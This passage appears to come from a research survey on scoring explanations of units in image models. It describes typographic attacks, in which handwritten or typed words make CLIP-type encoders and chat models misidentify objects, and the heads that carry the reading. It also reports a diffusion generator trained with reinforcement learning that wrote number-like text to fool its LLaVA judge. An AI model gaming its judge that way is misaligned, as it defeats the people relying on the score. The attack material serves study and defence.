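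Across 99 dual encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed word by 36. Thirteen of these models had only brief training and were wrong on 9 to 27 per cent of photographs even with the writing covered. The writing made almost no difference to their accuracy, probably because they had not learned to recognise written words. Excluding these models, the average drop for handwriting is 30 points.

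| Model | Trained by or on | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | OpenAI | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| SigLIP L/16-384 | Google's WebLI | 99.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| SigLIP SO400M/14-384 | Google's WebLI | 99.7 | 85.4 | 84.6 |

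OpenAI's original models are the weakest, and SigLIP is much better. The simulator in the last row, which Oikarinen and Weng used for neuron explanations, still chose the handwritten word over the object in about 15 per cent of cases. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared CLIP and SigLIP models trained on the same data, the gap was much smaller (averages of 69.0 and 75.8 per cent), so SigLIP's advantage doesn't come mainly from its loss function.

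Training data affect robustness to writing in images more than the number of parameters does, which had no clear effect. Seven ViT-B/16 models, each trained on about a billion samples, scored between 71.2 and 91.8 per cent, depending on how their developers had filtered the data. Longer training on more data can make a model less robust. One of these models scored 80.1 per cent, while a version trained on about 13 times as many samples from a larger collection scored 68.4 per cent. Robustness to writing may therefore be a sign that a model hasn't learned to read well.

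Multimodal chat models often have the same weakness. LLaVA uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, the worst encoder in the table for handwriting. When LLaVA 1.6 had to choose between the object and the word, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 97.5 to 58.4 per cent. The 34-billion version uses the same image encoder but fell only to 84.9 per cent, so a better language model can recover the object from an encoder that does badly by itself. Gemma 3 27B, which Ferrando and colleagues used to write explanations, scored 81.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1 and GPT-4o scored 96.8. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

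Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt left the results largely unchanged. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a LLaVA model with a more robust image encoder, but it did no better on SCAM than the original.

The errors also matter outside two-way tests. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers naming the requested object into simulated homes. In 40 of 59 episodes, the stickers misled a robot that used CLIP to identify objects, and it sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong one. The researchers had modified the robot so that CLIP could override its usual object detector, which doesn't respond to text, so the result applies to robots that rely on CLIP and not to the original system.

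### Which parts of the encoder read

Most of these image encoders are vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of the image. CLIP's version also has a class token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole image and becomes the image's final vector. Each attention head assigns a weight to every patch and adds a weighted sum of information from the patches to the class token.

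Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced reading to a small number of these heads. They wrote misleading words on ImageNet photographs and trained two linear probes at each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half, and was above 99 per cent in the final layer of every model tested.

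Their method then switches heads off:

1. It ranks all heads by the share of their attention that goes to patches containing text.
2. It switches them off in that order, skipping any that don't improve accuracy on images with misleading words.
3. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point, or after too many skips in a row.

The method affects at most about 10 per cent of the heads and requires no retraining. To check that the heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' attention to the image patches. Increasing it made CLIP's prediction match the written word more often.

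A head can attend to text without passing on what it says, however. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore measure attention and content together. Take any direction in a head's output. If Aⱼ is the attention weight of patch j and Vⱼ is what the patch contributes in that direction, the head's output is

F = Σ Aⱼ·Vⱼ

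and the effect of slightly raising the attention score sⱼ, from which the weight is computed, is

∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ·(Vⱼ − F)

A patch's effect is positive only if the patch contributes more than the weighted average, F. Suppose half of a head's attention goes to a patch with text. If that patch contributes 4 and the rest contribute 0, then F = 2 and the effect for the text patch is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1. If every patch contributes 4, the effect is 0, although the head attends to the text just as much. Liu and colleagues average the effect over many random directions and select the heads in which text patches have unusually large effects. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and needs no class labels.

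The table shows average accuracy for five CLIP models on three sets of photographs with misleading handwritten labels, and on ordinary photographs from ImageNet-100.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads suppressed | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 81.2 |
| Hufe and colleagues | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |

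The gains are large, but many errors remain. Accuracy on ordinary photographs drops only slightly on average, though Hufe and colleagues measured losses of 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on food for one model. Neither paper applies the method to a standalone SigLIP scorer, so we don't know how much it would help the simulator that Oikarinen and Weng used.

Switching off the selected heads in the image encoder helps much less in chat models, which usually take the patch vectors as input and not just the class token. Liu and colleagues tested this in three model families, using questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3, and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5.

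In a separate paper, the same group trained a sparse dictionary of features for each head. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 46.9 per cent on images with misleading text and a drop of up to 1 per cent on ordinary ones. A variant suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large, which nearly eliminates the drop.

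They also found that features that respond to writing have low Clarity. Qin and colleagues used Clarity, the average similarity between a feature's images, to measure interpretability. The images for one such feature had little in common except the similar words "Tamron" and "Tabor". A feature with a simple explanation can therefore still score low on Clarity if the explanation is about writing.

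### How writing changes an explanation's score

SCAM can make a scorer look safer than it is because, like SugarCrepe, it compares two texts for one image rather than two images for one text. Suppose the photograph of the clock has a similarity of 0.25 to "clock" and 0.20 to "taxi", while a street without taxis has a similarity of 0.10 to "taxi". The scorer passes the SCAM item but still ranks the clock above the street for the explanation "taxi".

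Test images can also contain writing that nobody added for the test. Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the images that activate a unit contain the same word, a scorer can give a high score to an explanation that names the wrong thing.

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 images. Sixty show a pizza and no writing, 40 show a menu board with the word "pizza" and no food, and 900 show neither. The scorer gives "pizza" a probability of 1 on the first two groups and 0 on the rest. One unit, in a classifier that can't read, activates on the 40 menu boards because of their shape and layout. Another unit, in a CLIP encoder, activates on both the food and the word.

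| Unit | Score of "pizza" | Score with writing covered | Score from a person's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu boards, in a classifier | 0.61 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Food and word, in CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The scores are correlations. The person sees the original images and takes "pizza" to mean the food. The menu unit never responds to pizza, yet the explanation scores 0.61, well above the average of 0.38 that Oikarinen and Weng's best method achieved on ResNet-50. A measure that uses only the most strongly activating images would give the explanation a perfect score. The classifier doesn't share the scorer's blind spot here, so covering the writing exposes the mistake.

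For the CLIP unit, covering the writing lowers both the activation and the predicted probability on the same 40 images. The correlation stays at 1.00, and the second score confirms the first. This can happen whenever a CLIP-type model scores a CLIP-type target. The "dog" feature that Qin and colleagues describe is a likely case, because its strongest images include written text.

### Covering the text

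A useful check must therefore compare the unit's activations, as well as the scores, before and after covering the writing. If "pizza" means the food, covering the writing should leave the activations roughly unchanged. In the example, they fall from 1 to 0 on 40 images, which shows that the explanation is incomplete even though its score hasn't changed.

Maini and colleagues provide most of the procedure, although they developed it to filter training data:

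1. A text detector marks the areas that contain writing. It doesn't have to recognise the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than a program that does.
2. A program fills each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP computes the similarity between the covered image and the original caption.

To test a unit, a researcher would replace the caption with the explanation and also run the target model on the covered images. Lin and colleagues' control is worth adding, because covering part of an image can change an activation even if that part contained no text. Neither group used the procedure on explanations of units.

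The check would take fairly little compute. Each image is run in its original, covered and control versions, so a test set of 10,000 images requires 30,000 runs of each image encoder, however many explanations the researcher wants to score. The check is less suitable for explanations meant to describe writing, such as "brand names" or "street signs with words on them". A detector will also miss some text, especially in crowded images.

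Another option is to suppress the reading heads in the scorer and leave the images unchanged. If this worked perfectly, the scorer would treat "pizza" as only the food, and the explanation would score 0.76 for the CLIP unit, as it does when a person scores it. But the correct explanation, "pizza or the written word 'pizza'", would also score 0.76, because the scorer could no longer detect the word. The lower score would at least give a researcher a reason to look at the images.

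Hufe and colleagues' probes suggest that a scorer may be able to use both the written word and the object in an image. The image's final vector contains enough information to identify the word, and often to predict the object too. Two images can each have a similarity of 0.3 to "pizza" and still be at right angles to each other, so a picture of the food and a picture of the word needn't have similar vectors. A rival explanation such as "a sign with writing on it" might distinguish them even when their similarity to "pizza" is the same.

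### A generator that wrote the answer

The weakness becomes more serious when a program searches for whatever the judge scores highly. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and used LLaVA to judge whether the pictures matched. The generator learned to write text in the picture that loosely resembled the requested number, instead of drawing that many animals.

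An explainer that only writes labels can't add text to a photograph, but text could appear in tests that use generated pictures, such as Ferrando and colleagues'. If the generator draws a sign with the explanation written on it, a unit that responds to written words may activate on the sign. The explanation will then pass even though the picture doesn't show the thing it names.

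## Shared training data, filtered data and reused encoders

If a scorer and its target both treat the word "pizza" as the food, they may have learned this separately or from a common source. The models' names are little help in telling which. Two models from different developers may have the same training data, one may have learned from data that the other selected, or one may contain a copy of the other's weights. Even if none of this applies, two models that learned the same task from similar web pages may have similar faults.

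### One dataset for two SigLIPs

Oikarinen and Weng used one SigLIP model to write explanations and another to score them, so that the scorer would not repeat the explainer's misunderstandings. But both models learned from WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and their texts. Hugging Face's *Model card for ViT-L-16-SigLIP-384* lists WebLI as the explainer's training data, and Zhai and colleagues describe a single training recipe for both models. Each model processed 40 billion English image-text pairs in batches of about 32,000, then 5 billion more at its final image resolution, with the same loss throughout. The scorer differs mainly in having more parameters and dividing an image into 729 patches instead of 576.

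If many web pages called guinea pigs "hamsters", both models would learn to apply the word too widely. A neuron that responds only to guinea pigs could then get the label "hamster" from one model and a high score from the other. Moving to the newer SigLIP 2 would not remove this risk, because its documentation, Google's *siglip2 so400m patch14 384*, also lists WebLI as the training data.

In this case the explainer and the scorer were trained on the same data. The target was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so it does not necessarily have the same confusion.

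### Data that CLIP selected

Two models trained on different datasets can also be related if one helped choose the other's training data. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a dataset that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images with their alt-text, the description a page supplies in case an image can't load. They then used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 to compute the similarity of each image to its text, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and discarded pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90 per cent of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion.

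*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold for the earlier LAION-400M as 0.3, while Maini and colleagues give 0.281. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse through its links. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, still consists of pairs that CLIP selected. It has about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

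The labelling system FALCON depends on CLIP even before it computes any score. It takes its candidate words from LAION-400M captions, and that collection excludes captions that CLIP rated as having low similarity to their images. FALCON can't draw words from those excluded captions.

Most later filters also derive from OpenAI's model. The filter for DataComp-1B, a public dataset of about a billion pairs, combines a CLIP score threshold with a search for images resembling ImageNet's. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a new filter on 357 million pairs with captions that people had checked, and kept the best 15 per cent of 12.8 billion web pairs. They started this filter from OpenAI's weights, but also tried one trained from scratch. Models trained on the second filter's selection averaged 54.8 per cent on 38 tests, compared with 56.0 per cent for the first,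 so developers could avoid relying on OpenAI's weights with a fairly small loss in performance.

Filtering by CLIP similarity is still common. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) found it a very strong baseline that its own method couldn't beat. According to *ReSpec* (2025), the builders of one video dataset kept a clip only if at least one frame had a CLIP similarity of 0.26 or more to the text. MetaCLIP's developers instead selected data by matching captions to a list of keywords and limiting how often each could appear, without using CLIP to check whether the image matched the caption.

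### What the filter leaves out

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs from the web, kept the top 30 per cent, and compared the data before and after. Pairs with English text passed 48 per cent of the time, which raised their share from 35.5 per cent to about 57 per cent. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. In photographs with a single face, software classified 42 per cent more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64 per cent more afterwards. Pairs from stock-photo sites passed at a rate 20 percentage points above the next-highest category of website.

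These figures don't show that CLIP rejected the pairs because of whom they depict. Hong and colleagues note that some groups of images may come more often from sites with careful alt-text. But filtering still leaves fewer examples of whatever it removed to train a model on.

The filter also seems to select for typical-looking pictures. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) examined generated pictures of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10. Those with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical real images of a class than to unusual ones, whether the researchers measured closeness with CLIP or with two other encoders.

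*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) measures how filtering training data with CLIP affects later models. In five comparisons with models trained on the baseline English data, models trained on CLIP-filtered data made fewer errors on Western-oriented tests, by 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. They made more errors on GeoDE, a set of photographs of everyday objects from around the world, by 2.1 to 6.1 points. Models trained on data from a different filter did even worse on GeoDE, so the cause may be strict filtering in general rather than anything peculiar to CLIP.

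Mistakes that CLIP can't detect pass through the filter, and their share of the data can grow. Suppose that of 1,000 image-caption pairs from the web, 600 have unrelated captions, 20 have binding errors (the right words attached to the wrong objects), and 380 are correct. A filter that detects every error except binding errors removes the 600, so binding errors rise from 2 per cent of the data to 5 per cent (20 of 400). Images of text can also pass, because CLIP rates a written word as similar to a caption that repeats it.

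### Chat models with a CLIP encoder inside

Two models are most closely related when one reuses the other's encoder. Developers of chat models often take CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train a small adapter to pass its output to a language model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tests whether such models fail on images that CLIP confuses. The researchers inspected pairs of images with similar CLIP vectors but different DINOv2 vectors, found a visible difference in each pair, and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

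Four volunteers answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and so got at least 91.4 per cent of the pairs right. GPT-4V got 38.7 per cent of the pairs right. Every other model except Gemini scored below 25 per cent, including LLaVA-1.5 at 24.7 and the original LLaVA at 5.5. A model that can't distinguish two images will tend to give the same answer for both, which gets one question right but fails the pair. We should therefore expect a score far below chance when the encoder doesn't separate the two images.

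To test whether the chat models inherited CLIP's blind spots, the researchers sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and correlated each chat model's scores on those patterns with CLIP's.

| Chat model | Correlation with CLIP |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 |
| Bard | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.72 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are known to contain CLIP's image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* presents their correlations with CLIP as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over, but Bard and Gemini, whose encoders Google had not published, correlate with CLIP about as well. They may have inherited something from CLIP, or counting and orientation may be hard for every model. The correlations are also imprecise because each is calculated from nine numbers. The approximate 95 per cent intervals are 0.49 to 0.97 for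 LLaVA-1.5 and −0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4V.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the encoder. The researchers trained versions of LLaVA on mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 features. LLaVA scored 5.5 per cent on MMVP with CLIP alone, 18.7 per cent with three quarters DINOv2, and 13.4 per cent with DINOv2 alone. But replacing CLIP completely with DINOv2 lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 81.8 to 68.5. Keeping both sets of features side by side avoided this loss and raised the MMVP score to 16.7 per cent.

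The test favours DINOv2, since the researchers selected pairs that it separates. Adding features from MAE, an encoder they did not use to select the pairs, is a fairer check. It raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7 to 27.3 per cent, close to the 28.0 per cent reached with DINOv2. This gain of about four pairs in 150 suggests that the encoder probably accounts for some of LLaVA-1.5's failures but not most of them. Westerhoff and colleagues' results for LLaVA 1.6 suggest that the language model matters too.

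Failures that LLaVA inherits from CLIP can affect scores like Chiaburu and colleagues', which depend on LLaVA's captions.

### Generators with a CLIP encoder inside

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion often reuse CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion was also trained on parts of LAION, including a subset that LAION's builders chose for attractiveness by applying a simple predictor to CLIP vectors.

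Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, tested whether texts that CLIP confuses lead to wrong pictures. Their system, MultiMon, works in three steps:

1. It compares all pairs of sentences in a collection and keeps the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity, provided that DistilRoBERTa, a text-only encoder, gives them a similarity below 0.7.
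2. A language model reads these pairs and describes general types of failure, such as ignoring negation or confusing "few" with "many".
3. A language model writes new pairs for each type, and CLIP computes their similarity. A pair counts as a success if the similarity exceeds 0.88.

MultiMon found 14 types of failure using GPT-4 and two collections of captions. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs produced the failure. Language models generated only 2 of the 14 types without the 150 examples, so GPT-4's prior knowledge alone does not explain the result.

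Tong and colleagues then generated pictures for 100 MultiMon pairs and 100 comparison pairs, using one of four generators, chosen at random, for both texts in each pair. They made the comparison pairs with the same procedure, but started from random captions instead of similar ones. Two of the researchers, who didn't know where a pair came from, judged whether each picture matched the first text, the second or neither. A pair failed if at least one picture didn't match its own text. Eighty per cent of the MultiMon pairs failed, compared with about 20 per cent of the comparison pairs.

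This is good evidence that high CLIP similarity can help find texts that generators draw wrongly. It is weaker evidence that CLIP causes the errors, because negation and exact numbers may be hard to draw with any text encoder. Tong and colleagues tested two generators that use other encoders on 27 texts from their own figures. DeepFloyd, which uses Google's language model T5, failed 70.8 per cent of the time, and DALL-E 3 failed 69.3 per cent, so the errors don't require CLIP's weights. However, the 27 texts were known failures, and the researchers ran no ordinary texts for comparison. These rates also count single texts, while the 80 per cent counts pairs with at least one error.

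The MultiMon paper also repeats the search with T5 in place of CLIP and finds eight types of failure. It describes two of them, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as unique to T5, although its list for CLIP also includes differences in time. The two encoders therefore share at least six of the eight types, even though T5 learned from text alone and with a different objective. GPT-4 named the types in both lists, which may make the lists look more alike than the failures are.

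One of the four generators was Stable Diffusion XL, which *LINE* and the CoSy benchmark use to generate pictures from explanations. If it produces similar pictures for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", a test that uses those pictures can't show which of the two describes a unit better.

### The same task on other data

*Eyes Wide Shut?* also compares dual encoders that share no weights. It turns the nine patterns into a matching test, with 15 image-text pairs for each pattern, and applies it to ten models from five families trained on different datasets. Larger networks and more data helped with only two patterns, colour and condition (for example, whether the ground is wet). The best model averaged 39.3 per cent. The SigLIP model that Oikarinen and Weng used as their simulator averaged 37.0, with 66.7 on colour but only 13.3 on position and 20.0 on orientation.

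Delisle and Perona note that MMVP, like Winoground, pairs images of different scenes. On their own test, which changes one detail of a single scene, all 22 dual encoders scored at or below chance. Training an encoder to match whole images to whole captions seems to produce weak binding, whichever of the usual datasets it is trained on.

That doesn't mean the models fail on the same items. The published scores for the nine patterns allow a rough check of whether related models have similar strengths and weaknesses. The table shows how four models' scores correlate with those of the simulator, SigLIP SO400M/14-384.

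| Model | Training data | Correlation with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M/14-224 | WebLI | 0.94 |
| MetaCLIP H/14 | Chosen by keyword | 0.95 |
| DFN H/14-224 | Chosen by Fang and colleagues' filter | 0.90 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14-224 | OpenAI's own collection | 0.68 |

MetaCLIP correlates with the simulator as closely as another version of the simulator does, although MetaCLIP and the simulator have no known training data in common. Two versions of OpenAI's L/14 that differ mainly in image resolution have a correlation of only 0.21. With 15 items per pattern, two items can easily move a model's score by 13 points. Correlations like these, including the ones for chat models, are therefore a poor guide to which models are related.

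### Separating a shared fault from a hard image

A better measure looks at individual images. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed one in 2020, based on a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If two models are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

e = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

If the share on which this actually happens is o, then

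κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

This is 0 if the models fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. In the invented cases below, each of two models is right on 800 of 1,000 images, so e = 0.68.

| Case | Both right | One right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 640 | 320 | 40 | 0 |
| Half the images easy, half hard | 680 | 240 | 80 | 0.25 |
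| A shared blind spot | 720 | 160 | 120 | 0.50 |

In the second case, both models are always right on the 500 easy images and right 60 per cent of the time on the hard ones, independently of each other. The models have nothing in common, yet κ is 0.25 because some images, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both. A positive κ therefore shows that errors overlap, but not whether the overlap comes from the images, the training data, the architecture or the objective.

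Comparing models that differ only in training data, architecture or loss can separate the causes of overlapping blind spots. Zhai and colleagues trained a softmax CLIP on WebLI alongside SigLIP, with the same data and architecture but a different loss. If κ is lower for this pair than for two SigLIP models with different starting weights, the loss accounts for some of the overlap. The effect of data can be tested with OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and MetaCLIP L/14, which have the same type of loss and encoder but different data. LAION models are less suitable for this comparison because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select their training data.

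Zhai and colleagues compared the accuracy of models trained with sigmoid and softmax losses, but not their errors on individual images. Accuracy was similar with large batches, but the sigmoid loss did better when the researchers corrupted training images or captions. Both losses reward a model for matching whole images to whole captions. If the models' errors overlap, this shared task could be the cause, so the comparison also needs a model trained without captions, such as DINOv2.

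Training data matter for at least one kind of fault. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that training data predict the social biases of image-text encoders.

Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional image classifiers with different architectures made remarkably similar errors, while the overlap between their errors and people's was little above chance. A second network is therefore a poor substitute for a person when checking the first. In 2021, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared many ImageNet models and found that errors became less correlated as training methods became more different. Changing the objective or dataset reduced the correlation more than changes within one method did. This suggests choosing a scorer that was trained differently from the target, not just one with a different architecture.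 However, both studies tested how models name objects, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for binding or for writing in an image.

### Whether large models converge

Differences in training may matter less as models improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued this in 2024, calling it the Platonic representation hypothesis. They reasoned that images and texts record the same world, that a model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent that world, and that a larger model is more likely to find one of them. To test this, they counted how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one model's vectors were also its nearest neighbours in another's. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, although the overlap remained far below its maximum.

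If representations do converge, scorers whose errors are independent of the target model's will become harder to find. But two models can have similar neighbours overall without sharing the same blind spots. For example, DINOv2 clearly separates the image pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that CLIP embeds almost identically.

A defender of shared training can also point out that models trained on real images often agree because they are right. A scorer and a target may both respond to lighthouses because both have learned what lighthouses look like. If two models are each right on 95 per cent of images and their errors are independent, both are right on about 90 per cent. Most of their agreement then comes from both being right, so a shared dataset is no reason to reject a high score.

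This reply works well for an explanation like "lighthouse" when the alternatives are "cat" and "beach". It works less well when the alternatives are as close as "apple" and "the fruit or the word 'apple'", because a scorer can be right on most images and still be wrong on the few where the two explanations differ.

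## What happens when the scorer is changed or humans are asked

If an explanation scores well partly because its explainer and scorer make the same mistakes, its score should fall more than those of other explanations when an unrelated scorer replaces the original. Oikarinen and Weng checked this in an appendix. Their explainer and simulator were both SigLIP models, so they repeated the scoring with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14-336 as the simulator.

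### Replacing SigLIP with CLIP

The comparison covers five sets of explanations for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places. Oikarinen and Weng produced two sets with their own method, identifying the concepts in each image with SigLIP for one set and with the dataset's labels for the other. The other three come from CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection, an older method that measures the overlap between a unit's activation map and labelled regions of images.

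| Explanations | ResNet-50, SigLIP simulator | ResNet-50, CLIP simulator | Change | ResNet-18, SigLIP simulator | ResNet-18, CLIP simulator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-made | 0.377 | 0.296 | −22% | 0.437 | 0.315 | −28% |
| Label-made | 0.292 | 0.255 | −13% | 0.339 | 0.283 | −17% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | −8% | 0.221 | 0.195 | −12% |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | −19% | 0.204 | 0.163 | −20% |
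| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | −14% | 0.156 | 0.128 | −18% |

The scores of the SigLIP-made explanations fell the most on both networks. Their lead over the label-made ones halved on ResNet-50, from 0.085 to 0.042, and shrank by two thirds on ResNet-18, from 0.098 to 0.033. Oikarinen and Weng accept that a related simulator raises the scores of these explanations. But the five methods still ranked in the same order on both networks.

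All the other scores fell too, which is what we should expect from a less accurate simulator. Suppose a simulator's predictions are those of a perfect judge plus random errors that have nothing to do with the unit. Then

measured correlation = true correlation × λ

where λ is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the perfect judge's. An explanation with a true correlation of 0.40 scores 0.36 if λ is 0.9, and 0.28 if λ is 0.7. Network Dissection makes no use of SigLIP and still lost about a fifth of its score, so a good part of the general decline probably comes from CLIP being a worse judge. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that this CLIP model is less powerful, and that its designers didn't intend it to recognise several things in one picture.

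If λ were the same for all explanations, every method would lose the same share of its score, so the label-made explanations can serve as a rough baseline. If the SigLIP-made explanations had lost only the same share as these, they would have scored 0.328 on ResNet-50 and 0.365 on ResNet-18. By this estimate, about 40 per cent of their drop comes from losing a related scorer. With Network Dissection as the baseline, the figure is only 10 per cent on ResNet-50 and 27 per cent on ResNet-18, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. CLIP-Dissect, which gets its labels from CLIP, fits the same pattern, since it lost the least when CLIP became the scorer.

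Oikarinen and Weng also tried the reverse experiment on ResNet-50, keeping the SigLIP simulator but using CLIP to write the explanations. CLIP's explanations scored 0.324 on average, compared with 0.377 for SigLIP's. The researchers attribute the difference to SigLIP being the stronger explainer, though its relationship to the simulator could also have contributed. CLIP's explanations still beat those made from labels, which scored 0.292, even though CLIP and the simulator belong to different families. Sharing a family with the simulator therefore can't be the only reason explanations written by a dual encoder score higher.

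The results don't include a combination in which one CLIP model writes the explanations and another CLIP model scores them. If the relationship between the two models had no effect, and each replacement multiplied the score by its own factor, this combination would score 0.377 × (0.324/0.377) × (0.296/0.377), or about 0.25. A clearly higher score would be more direct evidence that explanations score higher when the two models are related.

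Vocabulary also affects the score. SigLIP's vocabulary had 8,438 concepts, including common nouns that are not ImageNet classes. When Oikarinen and Weng restricted it to the 1,000 class names, SigLIP's score fell to 0.338, which removed nearly half of its lead over the explanations made from labels. SigLIP may also have had better information about the images, because an ImageNet label names only one object in a photograph, even if there are several.

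Replacing SigLIP with CLIP as the scorer can't detect mistakes that both models make, such as binding errors. The replacement, CLIP ViT-L/14-336, is also more easily misled by written words. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, it chose the handwritten word over the object far more often than the SigLIP simulator did. If a unit activates on menu boards, the switch could therefore raise the score of the wrong explanation "pizza".

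Changing the measure but keeping the same simulator is an even weaker check. Oikarinen and Weng also used ablation scoring, which replaces a unit's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the classifier's loss changes. A perfect explanation scores 1, and predicting the unit's average activation for every image scores 0. The SigLIP-made explanations again scored highest, at 0.073, followed by the label-made ones at 0.043 and CLIP-Dissect at 0.022. But the predictions still come from SigLIP, so any concept it misidentifies affects both measures.

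### Changing the scorer for language models

In embedding scoring of explanations for language model features, Paulo and colleagues found that a text encoder with 7 billion parameters didn't give significantly better scores than their usual one with 400 million. They consider the approach under-investigated. The result doesn't settle whether the larger encoder scores explanations more accurately, since both encoders could make the same mistakes. Higher scores wouldn't have settled it either, since they can be too high. A better test would be whether the larger encoder's scores agree more closely with people's judgments or with a known answer.

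Comparing different kinds of score is more informative. Paulo and colleagues compared several on the same 800 explanations and found that all were positively correlated, but some pairs disagreed considerably. Simulation agreed best with fuzzing and much less with embedding scoring. One reason is that simulation and fuzzing test whether an explanation identifies the right words in a passage, while embedding scoring tests only whether it identifies the right passages. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other, so the scores can disagree without either scorer being wrong.

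Even so, people's ratings point to a weakness in embedding scoring. Raters used a four-point scale to judge how well an explanation fitted a passage, and Paulo and colleagues averaged the ratings for each feature over at least five passages.

| Score | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

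In detection, a language model reads a whole passage and decides whether the explanation applies to it. Like embedding scoring, detection ignores which words activate the feature, yet its scores agreed with people's almost as well as simulation's did. Scoring passages instead of words therefore can't fully explain why embedding scoring agreed so poorly with people. Surprisal, which measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict the activating passages, did about as badly as embedding scoring. With only 81 explanations, small differences in this table mean little, but the gap between detection and embedding scoring is large.

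### Asking people to do the scorer's job

The most direct check on SigLIP is to have people judge whether a concept is present in each image, then compute the same correlation from their answers. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 randomly chosen units in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used fewer images and raters and reported different scores. The figures below are from the final version unless stated otherwise.

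The researchers first used SigLIP simulation to choose the five best methods. These were Oikarinen and Weng's SigLIP-based method, CLIP-Dissect, and three others:

- INVERT describes units with labels from a dataset.
- Describe-and-Dissect uses pretrained models to write a description of the images that activate a unit most.
- MAIA lets a language model run its own experiments on a unit.

Each method gave one explanation per unit, and Oikarinen and Weng's could use only one concept. The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw an explanation with 15 images and selected those that contained the concept.

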